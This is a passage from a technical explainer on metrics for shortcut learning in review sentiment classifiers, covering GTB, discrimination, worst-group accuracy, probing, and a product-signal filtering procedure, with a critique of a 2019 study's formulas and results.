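Subtracting the second line from the first gives the drop in accuracy:

βa + (1 − β)c − (a + c) / 2 = (β − 0.5)(a − c)

In the example this is 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points. The gap a − c belongs to the classifier, while β − 0.5 belongs to the experiment. GTB therefore falls as β rises even if the gap stays the same. The table keeps a at 0.96 and c at 0.80 throughout:

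| β | Biased-test accuracy | GTB | Lowest possible GTB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.896 | 98.2% | 83.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.912 | 96.5% | 71.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.928 | 94.8% | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.944 | 93.2% | 55.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.960 | 91.7% | 50.0% |

In a real experiment, each value of β needs a newly trained classifier, and the gap a − c will probably widen as the classifier gives more weight to product names. GTB then falls with β for two reasons, and only a plot of a − c against β shows how much the classifier itself has changed.

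The last column shows the GTB of a classifier that gets every conflicting review wrong. This is 1 / (2β), so the lowest possible score depends on β. At β = 0.6, a GTB of 95% means that accuracy on conflicting reviews is only 58% of accuracy on agreeing ones, while at β = 1.0 it means 90%.

For a given β, GTB depends only on the ratio c / a, and two classifiers with the same ratio can differ greatly in usefulness:

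| | Strong classifier | Weak classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing reviews (a) | 96% | 60% |
| Conflicting reviews (c) | 80% | 50% |
| Biased test | 94.4% | 59.0% |
| Balanced test | 88.0% | 55.0% |
| Drop | 6.4 points | 4.0 points |
| GTB at β = 0.9 | 93.2% | 93.2% |

The weak classifier is barely better than random guessing, which would have a GTB of 100%. Reporting the difference instead of the ratio does not solve this problem. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) uses such a difference, the "unbiased accuracy gap", which is accuracy on the ordinary test set minus accuracy on a balanced one. By that measure the weak classifier looks better than the strong one, because it has less accuracy to lose.

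A GTB above 100% means the classifier did better on conflicting reviews than on agreeing ones. That can happen by chance, because the conflicting reviews are easier, or because a method for reducing the shortcut has overcorrected.

### Generalisation onto unknown

The score for new products is also a ratio:

GU = 100% × accuracy on unseen products / accuracy on seen products

GU has the same weakness, in that it doesn't measure how well a classifier performs overall. A classifier that scores 88% on unseen products and 90% on seen ones has a GU of 97.8%, and so does one that scores 53.8% and 55%. The running example has no GU because the score requires a classifier trained on balanced data.

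### Discrimination

Discrimination comes from research on fairness, where the groups are usually groups of people. Bouvier and colleagues apply it to products. For a label y,

disc(y) = | P(ŷ = y | products that favour y) − P(ŷ = y | other products) |

where ŷ is the predicted label. With two labels, disc is the same for both.

In the example's biased test, 90% of the reviews of products that favour the positive label are positive. The classifier labels 96% of these positive reviews correctly and mislabels 20% of the negative ones, so it labels 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 88.4%, of these products' reviews positive. For the other products, the figure is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.04, or 11.6%. The discrimination is the difference between the two rates, 0.768.

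Much of this difference is correct, since the true shares of positive reviews are 90% and 10%. Their difference, 2β − 1 = 0.8, is the discrimination of a perfectly accurate classifier, and Bouvier and colleagues divide by it. In terms of a and c,

disc = [βa + (1 − β)(1 − c)] − [(1 − β)c + β(1 − a)] = (2β − 1)(a + c − 1) + (a − c)

and so

disc / (2β − 1) = (a + c − 1) + (a − c) / (2β − 1)

In the example, the ratio is 0.76 + 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.96. The first term rises with accuracy and the second with the gap, so a high ratio can come from either high accuracy or bias. A classifier that ignores the product has a ratio of 0.80 if it is right 90% of the time and 0.96 if it is right 98% of the time, and the second value is the same as in the example, where the gap is 16 points.

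Bouvier and colleagues treat a ratio of 1 as the benchmark for an accurate classifier that is invariant to the product. Among classifiers that ignore the product, only a perfect one has this ratio. But a classifier with a = 0.98 and c = 0.82 also has a ratio of 1, because its two kinds of error cancel out at β = 0.9.

For a fixed gap, the ratio falls as β rises because its second term shrinks, even if the classifier does not change. With a = 0.96 and c = 0.80, the ratio is 1.56 at β = 0.6, 1.16 at 0.7, 1.03 at 0.8, 0.96 at 0.9 and 0.92 at 1.0. Bouvier and colleagues also saw the ratio fall with β in their experiments and called this counter-intuitive.

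Discrimination is much easier to read on the balanced test. There 2β − 1 is zero, the first term disappears, and

disc = a − c

The example classifier labels 58% of reviews positive for products that favour the positive label and 42% for the others. Since the true shares are now equal, this 16-point difference is all error. This comparison also fits the condition Veitch and colleagues derive for star ratings, that predictions may depend on the product only through the true label. A classifier that meets the condition has the same accuracy on agreeing and conflicting reviews of each label, so a gap in accuracy shows a violation. A gap of zero does not prove that the condition holds, because opposite errors on different products can cancel.

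### Worst-group accuracy

Most later work reports neither GTB nor discrimination. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, call worst-group accuracy the most common metric. A group is one combination of label and nuisance value, and the score is the lowest accuracy in any group:

worst-group accuracy = min over all y and s of P(ŷ = y | Y = y, S = s)

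The formulas in the survey count wrong predictions instead of right ones, evidently by mistake. If all products in the example are equally hard, worst-group accuracy is c, or 80%. The survey lists two alternatives to worst-group accuracy. The mean over all groups equals balanced-test accuracy here, and accuracy on conflicting groups chosen in advance is c by definition.

Average accuracy can be high even when accuracy on some groups is low. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to recognise toxic online comments. They used 16 groups, each combining one of two labels with one of eight identities that a comment may mention, such as a religion. Average accuracy was 92.6%, but accuracy on the worst group was 59.0%.

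Such a difference need not come from a shortcut. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, found on the same kind of data that the lowest accuracy in any combination of label and identity mostly tracked how often a model answered "toxic". A model that rarely gives that answer misses toxic comments about all identities. In the running example, suppose the classifier leans towards the positive label and gets 90% of conflicting positive reviews right but only 70% of conflicting negative ones. Then c is still 80%, and GTB and discrimination are unchanged because they depend only on averages over the two labels. Worst-group accuracy, however, falls to 70%.

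Marchenko and Somov deal with this by averaging the two labels within each identity before taking the minimum. For product identity, that would hide the shortcut, because each product has one agreeing label and one conflicting label, and their average is 88% for every product. Averaging the conflicting reviews of both labels, which gives c, avoids both problems.

The lowest observed group accuracy also tends to fall as the number of groups grows, simply by chance. Fifty products and two labels make 100 groups. If true accuracy is 80% on the conflicting reviews of every product, and the test has 100 of these reviews per product, the lowest of the 50 observed accuracies will be about 71% on average. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of image datasets for tests of this kind, makes the same argument and proposes averaging the few worst groups instead. In its experiments, when the three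 worst groups were used to choose between models, the chosen models almost always performed more equally across groups in the settings with the most groups.

Marchenko and Somov are less hopeful about such remedies. They compared prompts for a language model, Gemma 3 12B, on three classification tasks. On the toxicity data, the worst group remained the worst in fewer than half of the random resamples of the test set. On MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, 17 of 22 prompts significantly improved overall test accuracy. When they divided the same predictions into ten random groups, no improvement in the worst group was significant, although the average size of the differences was the same. Smoothed versions of the minimum gave more repeatable results, but only because they ranked the prompts in almost the same order as the plain mean.

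The minimum can also understate an improvement. In a third task, toxicity in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the worst language, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst, so the reported gain in the minimum was only 2.4 points. *Out of Spuriousity* distinguishes the worst group, which depends on the classifier, from the minority group, which depends only on the data. The conflicting reviews are a minority group in this sense, so comparing two classifiers on c, the accuracy on these reviews, uses the same reviews for both. This makes c the better headline figure, with the accuracies of the worst few products as a supplement.

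### Identifiability

The scores so far use only predictions. Identifiability uses the classifier's internal representation H, the list of numbers that it computes from a review before choosing a label. In fastText, H is the average of the word vectors. The analyst trains a second classifier g, called a probe, to recover the product from H:

identifiability = P(g(H) = S), on reviews that the probe has not seen

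The probe's result should be compared with the share of the most common product, which is 2% if there are 50 equally common products. Bouvier and colleagues' probe was a small neural network with hidden layers of 100 and 200 units, trained for ten passes over the data. In the target-bias experiments, the probe had to name the product. In the experiments on new products, it only had to tell whether the product belonged to the half used for training.

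A probe that predicts which of 50 products a review is about detects shortcuts very poorly. A classifier can exploit popularity using only the label a product favours, without identifying the product. If H contains only this information about the product, the probe can narrow the choice to 25 products and be right 4% of the time instead of 2%. In the running example, the classifier's predictions alone raise the probe's accuracy on balanced data from 2% to just 2.3%, despite the 16-point gap. Bouvier and colleagues measured probe accuracy less than two points above the majority share and concluded that an apparently invariant representation does not guarantee an invariant model. Their conclusion is right, but with so many products, the probe's accuracy could hardly have been much higher even for a classifier that stored only each product's favoured label.

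The probe is more sensitive when it predicts the product's favoured label. On balanced data, chance accuracy is then 50%, and a probe given only the example classifier's predictions is 58% accurate. In general, the best possible probe for this task has an accuracy of at least 50% + (a − c) / 2.

#### Information that comes from the label

On biased data, a probe can identify the product even if the classifier has stored nothing about products. With two products at β = 0.9, a probe on a perfect sentiment classifier is right 90% of the time, because most positive reviews belong to one product. With 50 products, the same effect gives 3.6% accuracy, close to the 4% from a representation that stores each product's favoured label.

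Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove the stronger result that, under simplifying assumptions, a linear probe for the nuisance gives weight to main-task features even when the nuisance's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The main-task features help the probe separate the classes by a wider margin. They also show that a probe can be exactly as accurate on a representation without nuisance features as on one with them.

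*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) avoids the simplest form of the problem by training and testing the probe on data in which label and nuisance are independent. The classifiers predicted the sentiment of tweets, and the nuisance was the writer's race, inferred largely from dialect. The probe recovered race with 64.5% accuracy from a classifier trained on balanced data and 73.5% from one trained on data with an 80:20 bias. Because the probe's own data were balanced in both cases, the higher figure cannot come from guessing race from sentiment.

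Reducing a product probe's accuracy to chance on biased data would be the wrong goal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) proves that if label and attribute are associated, a representation that is independent of the attribute but still useful for the label must depend on the attribute within each label. Here, an accurate representation reveals sentiment, and on biased data sentiment reveals something about the product. To remove that information, the representation has to treat equally positive reviews of two products differently.

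Separate probes trained on the positive and the negative reviews detect such a dependence. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports results from probes of this kind, which show that leakage can be low overall without being low within each label.

#### Information that a probe misses

A low score may only mean that the probe was too weak. Elazar and Goldberg trained their sentiment classifier jointly with a second network that predicted the writer's race from the classifier's representation, and they trained the classifier to make those predictions less accurate. The second network's accuracy fell to 49.0%, no better than chance. They then trained a new probe with the same design and data on the finished representation, and it reached 56.0%.

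Different kinds of probe also give different results. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests a method for removing information by running several probes on its output. On tweets from the same source as Elazar and Goldberg's, where guessing gives 50.1%, a neural network reached 52.9%, a support vector machine 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour method 57.3%. The neural network alone would have revealed less than half of the leakage that the nearest-neighbour method found. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls a probe's failure to find information "poor evidence for the absence of that information".

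A more powerful probe's high accuracy on real labels may partly reflect memorisation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews work in which researchers gave probes random labels that could only be memorised, and non-linear probes still did well. It also describes comparisons with networks whose weights are random, from which a probe can still recover a surprising amount of information. A product probe should at least have such a baseline, and its test reviews should be new to both the probe and the classifier.

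#### Information that the classifier does not use

A representation can contain information about the product even if that information has no effect on the predictions. In the balanced half of Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, knowing the writer's race did not help to predict sentiment on average, yet the probe recovered race well above chance. Belinkov describes a simpler case, in which every training example has the same value of some property. The property then cannot help the model to fit the training labels, but a probe may still learn to recover it.

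In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) tested directly whether a language model uses the information that a probe detects in its activations. They took a probe that detects whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and split these activations into features. The features most important to the probe overlapped by about 12% with those most important to the model. Switching off features important to both changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random features.

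The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects and reports that some internal components strongly influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. Other components had no influence on the answer, even though the count could be read from them clearly.

Elazar and Goldberg prove that, on data balanced for both label and attribute, if no classifier can recover the attribute from the representation, the predictions treat the groups alike. No experiment can establish that every classifier would fail, because it can test only some of them. Identifiability is useful for locating product information within a model, but a − c measures the effect of that information on predictions more directly and takes less work.

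### What to report together

Part of the gap may exist only because the conflicting reviews are harder to classify. Kumar and colleagues therefore compare accuracy on conflicting examples with that of a "clean" classifier, one that does not use the nuisance:

spuriousness score = | 1 − c / c(clean) |

They train the clean classifier only on examples with a single value of the nuisance. For products, the control classifier trained at β = 0.5 is a more practical reference, because its training data covers all the products. If the control classifier scores 90% on the conflicting reviews in the example, the spuriousness score is 1 − 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.11. The score ignores the sign of the difference, so an overcorrected classifier that beats the clean one on these reviews also gets a worse score.

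Kumar and colleagues checked the score on artificial text, where they could change the nuisance directly and measure how much the prediction changed. The correlation between the score and the change in prediction was 0.83. This supports using accuracy on conflicting reviews as a sign of reliance on the nuisance, though the nuisance is much easier to isolate in artificial text than product identity is in real reviews.

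A report on the running example could read as follows, with invented standard deviations over 20 random pairings of products and labels:

| Quantity at β = 0.9 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased-test accuracy | 94.4% | 0.4 |
| Balanced-test accuracy | 88.0% | 0.9 |
| Agreeing reviews (a) | 96.0% | 0.4 |
| Conflicting reviews (c) | 80.0% | 1.7 |
| Gap (a − c) | 16.0 points | 1.9 |
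| GTB | 93.2% | 0.8 |

The first two rows show whether the classifier performs well, which GTB can't show. From the next three, a reader can calculate the accuracy at any other test bias. GTB is then mainly useful for comparison with earlier work, and it should be reported with its β. Adding a and c for the control classifier also helps. If a and c differ between positive and negative reviews, the table should include all four accuracies.

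The spread comes from the finite test set and from the training run, including the random pairing. With 200 agreeing and 200 conflicting reviews, the gap in the example has a standard error of about three points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 10 to 22. With 2,000 of each, the interval runs from 14 to 18. Measuring the spread from training requires repeating the whole experiment.

A standard deviation computed from only a few training runs is unreliable. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026), a study of image recognition, the standard deviation of one accuracy measure was 0.003 over the first three runs and 0.0245 over all five.

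Marchenko and Somov compare two candidates on the same test examples with a paired bootstrap. They draw thousands of resamples within each combination of group and label, score both candidates on each resample, and look at the spread of the score differences.

The best score among many candidates needs a further correction because it is partly due to luck. On the toxicity data, the best of the 36 prompts improved worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points, but chance alone would have produced a best gain of 2.7 points on average even if none of the prompts were better than the original. Similarly, an analyst who tries dozens of settings and reports the highest GTB tends to overstate it. Choosing the setting on one set of reviews and measuring the scores on another removes this inflation.

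## Filtering reviews to strengthen the product signal

A classifier can exploit a product's popularity only if it can identify the product from the text. The sampling procedure for target bias changes the link between product and label but not the link between text and product. To vary that second link too, Bouvier and colleagues filtered their datasets before running the tests. They discarded reviews that reveal little about their product, such as "Great, would buy again", and kept those that mention details such as the lens mount or the plot.

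This filter makes products easier to recognise, which creates a harder test, whereas most filters in this field aim to remove a bias. Product and label stay independent after filtering. The analyst then adds a target bias or holds out products, as with unfiltered data.

### Scoring a review

The filter needs a second classifier, trained to guess the product from the text. If P̂(s | x) is the probability it gives to the correct product s for a review x, the review's score is

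log P̂(s | x) − log P(s)

A score of zero means that the text did not help to identify the product. A negative score means that it pointed towards other products. With 50 equally common products, −log P(s) is ln 50, or 3.91 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), and the scores look like this:

| Probability given to the correct product | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.50 | 3.22 |
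| 0.10 | 1.61 |
| 0.02 (no better than guessing) | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.69 |

A review at 0.50 stays in the dataset, while one at 0.01 is likely to be removed. A single distinctive word can be enough to keep a review. Suppose a word is ten times as common in reviews of one camera as in reviews of the other 49 products. One occurrence raises the odds that the review is about that camera from 1:49 to 10:49, which is a probability of 17% and a score of 2.14. If a second such word counts as independent evidence, the score rises to 3.51.

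The average score approximates a lower bound on the mutual information between text and product, I(X; S) = H(S) − H(S | X). The true uncertainty H(S | X) is unknown, so the product classifier's average loss on held-out reviews takes its place:

average of −log P̂(s | x) ≈ H(S | X) + average divergence between true and estimated probabilities

The divergence is never negative, so an imperfect product classifier overstates the remaining uncertainty and understates the information. If the true information were 3.0 nats and the divergence 0.4, the average score would be about 2.6. This lower bound is only approximate because the sample is finite and H(S) is estimated by counting reviews. Scoring held-out reviews is essential because a classifier may have memorised the product of each training review, which could push the average above the true value.

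*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) defines a score of the same form, but for the label instead of the product. The average score measures how much information a given family of models can use, rather than all the information in the text. The 2019 estimates can therefore be read as measuring what fastText can learn about the product, which is the more relevant quantity when the sentiment classifier being tested is fastText.

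Bouvier and colleagues print a slightly different formula from the one above. It uses the average H(S) for every review instead of −log P(s) for the review's own product. The two formulas agree when all products are equally common, but otherwise the printed one scores reviews of common products too high. Suppose H(S) is 3.8 nats and two reviews contain no information about which product they describe. If the first review's product has 5% of all reviews and the second's has 1%, the first scores about +0.8 and the second about −0.8, although both should score zero.

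The formula also averages over the products the text might be about, so a reader could take it to measure the classifier's certainty. The two readings give very different scores when the classifier is confident but wrong. If it assigns 95% probability to the wrong camera and spreads the rest evenly over the other products, the review scores about −3.0 by its recorded product but +3.5 by the classifier's certainty. The lower bound in the appendix uses the recorded product, so the formula probably does too.

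### The rejection procedure

Algorithm 2 in the 2019 study works as follows:

1. Divide the reviews into batches. The study used ten.
2. For each batch, train the product classifier on all the others and score the reviews in the batch left out.
3. Pool the scores and find the α-quantile, the value below which a share α of them lies.
4. For each product, count the positive and the negative reviews below that value, and take the smaller count, n.
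5. Discard the n lowest-scoring positive reviews and the n lowest-scoring negative reviews of that product.
6. Repeat from step 1 with the remaining reviews.

Bouvier and colleagues ran two rounds, with α set to 1/4 and then to 1/3.

Steps 4 and 5 keep label and product independent. Suppose a product has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, of which 300 positive and 200 negative ones fall below the threshold. The procedure discards 200 of each and leaves 800 of each. Discarding every review below the threshold would leave 700 positive and 800 negative ones, so the product would become predictive of the negative label. The drawback of the procedure is that it keeps 100 uninformative positive reviews.

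Filtering can change each product's share of the dataset. A novel whose reviewers write mostly in general terms, for example, can lose far more reviews than a camera. Both generalisation tests require fixed product shares, so the analyst has to recheck the shares after filtering.

### Sizes and information estimates

This table gives the number of reviews at each stage, followed by the estimated information between text and product:

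| Dataset | Unfiltered | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 103k; 1.68 | 76k; 2.21 | 48k; 2.86 |
| Amazon books | 142k; 1.22 | 105k; 2.22 | 68k; 2.60 |
| Amazon electronics | 129k; 2.62 | 100k; 3.09 | 71k; 3.34 |
| Amazon music | 101k; 2.20 | 73k; 2.89 | 48k; 3.15 |

If the values are in nats and the products are equally common, the geometric mean probability assigned to the correct product rose from 11% to 35% on Yelp and from 27% to 56% on electronics. Two rounds of filtering raised books only to the level where electronics started, so the kind of product matters about as much as the filter.

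Some increase is automatic, because discarding the lowest scores raises the average of the rest. If the scores of the 76,000 Yelp reviews kept after the first round had not changed, the 27,000 discarded reviews would have averaged about 0.19 nats, close to no information. The same calculation for books gives −1.6 nats, meaning that the discarded reviews misled the product classifier. These figures are rough because the estimate after filtering comes from a newly trained classifier.

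The published sizes do not match the printed procedure. At most a share α of the reviews can lie below the threshold, and taking the smaller count can only reduce the number discarded. But the second round on Yelp removed 28,000 of 76,000 reviews, about 37%, when the limit was 33%. Six of the eight steps exceed their limit, and rounding can explain only one of them. Taking the larger count instead would explain removals above α, but not the two electronics steps, which removed less than α (22% and 29%). A replication should therefore match the published sizes rather than rely on α.

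### Filters with other aims

Other common filters can look similar in a dataset's documentation and have quite different effects:

| What the filter discards | Dataset size | Difficulty | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that reveal little about their product | About half remained in 2019 | The product shortcut becomes easier to learn | Likely to fall if training is biased and the test is not |
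| Surplus reviews of each product's more common label | Twice the rarer label, for each product | Popularity no longer helps | Tends to fall on ordinary tests |
| Reviews above a cap per product | Depends on the bestsellers | Products become harder to recognise | Can rise or fall |
| Examples that a simple model finds easy | Often a third or less | Much harder, for people as well | Falls sharply |
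| Examples that add little to training | Chosen in advance | Meant to stay the same | Nearly unchanged until the cuts are deep |

#### Balancing and capping

Bouvier and colleagues balanced the labels within each product before they applied their own filter. Balancing can lower average accuracy while raising accuracy on the hardest cases. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, used a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. They compared a random tenth of the set with a tenth balanced across the four combinations of bird and background. Balancing lowered average accuracy from 96.7% to 93.7% but raised accuracy on the worst combination from 62.2% to 92.7%.

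Results on text are less encouraging. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 40% of the training data in ten datasets, two of them text. Worst-group accuracy on toxic comments was 72.0% after balancing and 77.4% after random selection, compared with 57.6% and 60.5% on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task. The rarest groups had too few examples for complete balance, which may partly explain why balancing did worse than random selection.

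A cap on reviews per product, such as IMDb's, limits the influence of bestsellers. If one product has 10,000 reviews and 49 others have 200 each, a cap of 200 reduces the dataset from 19,800 reviews to 10,000. If the reviews to keep are chosen at random, each product's share of positive reviews stays the same on average. The cap therefore does not remove a target bias, but it does give a classifier fewer examples from which to learn a bestseller's name.

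Many datasets have a minimum number of reviews instead of a cap, and choosing the 50 most-reviewed products is an extreme case of such a minimum. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025) examines minimum-activity rules for recommendation systems. With a minimum of five, one method's ranking score rose from 0.0108 to 0.0212 on Yelp but fell from 0.0078 to 0.0070 on Amazon CDs. The rule changed the test data as well as the training data, so a higher score does not show that the system improved.

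#### Removing easy examples

AFLite, a filter described in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020), is similar in form to Algorithm 2. It repeatedly trains simple classifiers on random parts of the data, scores the examples they have not seen and discards some. However, it scores how predictable the label is rather than the product. It discards the examples with the most predictable labels in order to remove shortcuts without having to name them.

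On SNLI, another sentence-pair dataset, AFLite cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000. When the researchers trained and tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on filtered data, its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so some of the discarded examples must have been easy simply because they were clear.

A low score on filtered data does not mean that training on it produces a worse classifier. Le Bras and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on 182,000 examples selected by milder filtering. On sentence pairs that share many words but in which neither sentence follows from the other, this model scored 94.1%, compared with 88.4% after training on all the data and 56.6% after training on 182,000 random examples.

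When reviews are balanced within each product, product names do not predict the label, so this kind of filter would do little about them. It would mostly discard plainly worded opinions such as "terrible, I want my money back".

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, applied AFLite only to test data, using each of 18 language models to choose the examples. When the strongest model chose them, no model scored above 45% on MultiNLI, where most had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. The ranking of the models changed with the model used for filtering. Filtering disproportionately kept examples whose labels people disagreed about, which in review data would probably include many three-star reviews.

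Models also did particularly badly on test sets filtered with the same pretrained model. Similarly, the 2019 study by Bouvier and colleagues used fastText with the same settings to recognise products and to classify sentiment. Their filter keeps the reviews whose product fastText can recognise, so the filtered data may be harder for fastText than for a classifier that picks up different product cues. A comparison of several classifiers should repeat the filtering with a different product classifier.

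#### Pruning to save computation

Data pruning aims to train on fewer examples without losing accuracy, but random deletion is often hard to beat. *Swift Cross-Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports overall improvements over random deletion on text datasets of 2.57% after removing 10% of the examples and 1.19% after removing 70%. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, discarded about 40% of one set of photographs with negligible loss, but the scoring methods they tested were only about two points better than random selection at that level. When very little data remained, random selection did better than either method, probably because a small training set needs both easy and hard examples.

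Pruning methods often rank examples by a model's error on them early in training. If a shortcut is easy to learn, this ranking mainly separates examples that agree with the shortcut from those that conflict with it. Fazla and Hashemi prove for a simplified network that, early in training, the expected loss is below log 2 on agreeing examples and above log 2 on conflicting ones, where log 2 is the loss from giving both classes equal probability. On the bird photographs, keeping the easiest tenth of examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 39.9%, and keeping the hardest tenth gave 88.1%.

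This can be reconciled with the good results that Mulchandani and Kim (2025) got by discarding hard examples in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*. On MultiNLI, where the misleading feature is strong, they discarded hard examples only from the groups in which that feature agrees with the label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.9%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.1%. Where the feature was too weak to affect which examples were hard, discarding the hardest examples of every class also helped, for instance on photographs of faces in which a tenth of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Their explanation is that a network learns a shortcut mainly from examples whose real content is hard to learn. In one experiment, they drew a line through 100 training images of one class (0.2% of the training set). When these were the hardest images, the network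 assigned almost every test image of another class to that class if it contained the line, but it made almost no such mistakes when they were the easiest.

If the same holds for reviews, those with a vague opinion and many product names are the most harmful training examples. The 2019 filter keeps these and discards vague reviews with no product names, so the information estimates may understate how much it strengthens the shortcut.

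In any case, difficulty is not a reliable criterion for selecting text data. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept the hardest 40% of examples, worst-group accuracy was 63.0% on toxic comments and 46.0% on MultiNLI, both more than 14 points lower than with random selection.

#### Making a bias stronger

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, have the purpose closest to that of the 2019 filter. They argue that filtering a bias out of the training data leaves subtler biases that are harder to study, so researchers should strengthen biases and test whether models can overcome them. In one version, they automatically grouped similar texts, trained on the examples with the most common label in their group, and tested on the others. If the groups were products, this would mean training only on agreeing reviews and testing only on conflicting ones.

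RoBERTa scored 50.5% on the conflicting test examples when trained on the 79% of MultiNLI that remained after filtering, compared with 71.9% when trained on all the data. Reif and Schwartz strengthened the link between the misleading feature and the label, as β does in a target-bias test. Bouvier and colleagues strengthened the link between text and product and set β separately, so an analyst can measure the effect of each.

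### Side effects

Besides changing the product signal, the product filter is more likely to remove short reviews, because they contain few clues to the product. If one word in 50 is specific to the product, a review of ten words has an 18% chance of containing at least one such word, and a review of 100 words has an 87% chance. The remaining reviews will therefore tend to be longer. Long reviews often mix praise and criticism, and because fastText averages over all the words, a single word such as "dull" has less effect in them.

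Filtering also makes general expressions of opinion rarer, because the uninformative reviews it removes often contain nothing else. A classifier then sees fewer examples of the words that indicate sentiment for any product, which could lower its accuracy on unseen products even if it ignored product names.

Filtering raises the proportion of duplicates. With ten batches, two copies of a review have a 90% chance of falling into different ones. The product classifier has then already seen the text with its product, so both copies are likely to score highly and be kept. Duplicates should therefore be removed before filtering. Reviews filed under the wrong product tend to score low and are filtered out, which makes the data cleaner but also makes the actual target bias stronger than in the unfiltered set at the same nominal β.

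### Random deletion as a control

The 2019 study compared its filtered sets only with the unfiltered data, which had about twice as many reviews as the sets left after two rounds of filtering. A change in the scores could therefore come from the smaller size. A control would randomly delete as many reviews from each combination of product and label as the filter removed, so that the size, label balance and product shares match those of the filtered set.

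Reducing the size of the training set can lower accuracy by itself. For RoBERTa on SNLI, training on a random 92,000 examples reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 88.3%, so about four of the 30 points lost with AFLite could be due to size. Reif and Schwartz removed much less data from MultiNLI, and a model trained on their random control set scored 71.9% on conflicting examples, the same as one trained on the full set. They could therefore attribute the whole drop after filtering to which examples they had removed.

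Reducing the training set can also make a shortcut look stronger without changing average accuracy much. On the bird photographs, Fazla and Hashemi report that worst-group accuracy fell from 81.2% with the full training set to 62.2% with a random tenth of it, while average accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 96.7%. A filter that removed nine tenths of the data for any reason might have appeared to strengthen the shortcut.

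Random deletion does not control for length. For that, the analyst can draw a second random set with the same distribution of lengths as the filtered one. In this invented example, all classifiers have a training bias of 0.9:

| Training and test data | Reviews | Agreeing | Conflicting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100,000 | 96% | 80% | 16 points |
| Random half | 50,000 | 95% | 77% | 18 points |
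| Random half, lengths matched | 50,000 | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| Filtered half | 50,000 | 95% | 71% | 24 points |

The increase from the first row to the last is eight points. Based on the controls, two of these points are due to size and two to length, which leaves four for the product signal.

A single random draw may be unusual, so the deletion needs repeating. *Dataset Pruning from First Principles* (2026) reports 200 selection and training runs for each combination of method and dataset size in its main comparison on IMDb. It also selects only from the training half, so all its classifiers are tested on the same reviews. The product filter changes both halves, so the analyst should also test every classifier on one common set of unfiltered held-out reviews. If the gap is wider only on the filtered test set, the change in test reviews explains it, but if it is also wider on the common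 set, the classifier has learned to rely more on the product.

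## What the tests found on review datasets

In 2019, Bouvier and colleagues ran both tests on four review datasets: Amazon books, Amazon electronics, Amazon music and Yelp. They picked the 50 most-reviewed products in each and balanced the labels, which left an average of about 2,000 to 2,800 reviews per product.

They trained fastText with the settings its developers recommend, including a learning rate of 0.25 and five passes over the training data. They ran each test on the unfiltered reviews, again after one round of the product filter, and again after two.

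### Target bias

The training bias β was 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0. GTB, which compares balanced-test with biased-test accuracy, fell as β rose and with each round of filtering. The paper shows these results only as curves, without the GTB values or the underlying accuracies, so the sizes of the drops are unclear.

Part of the fall with β follows automatically from the formula for GTB. The fall with filtering is more informative because, at a fixed β, it means fastText did worse on conflicting reviews relative to agreeing ones.

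Discrimination rose with both β and filtering, though some of that increase is mechanical. When divided by 2β − 1, it still rose with filtering but fell with β. The algebra given earlier accounts for this fall, because the same gap between agreeing and conflicting accuracy adds less to the ratio at a high β. The fall therefore need not mean that fastText became less biased as its training data became more biased. At β = 1.0, the setting with the strongest bias, the ratio equals 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy on agreeing reviews, so conflicting reviews have no effect on it.

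The probe predicting the product from fastText's internal representation did less than two points better than always guessing the most common product. The product was much easier to predict from the reviews themselves, so training on sentiment evidently left little product information in the representation. As explained earlier, such a low score does not rule out a shortcut. Bouvier and colleagues concluded the same, though they acknowledged studying only one case.

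### Unseen products

The table gives the mean GU, the accuracy on unseen products as a percentage of the accuracy on seen ones, with its standard deviation over the 50 random splits of the products:

| Dataset | Unfiltered | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 99.4 ± 0.5 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 99.0 ± 1.0 |
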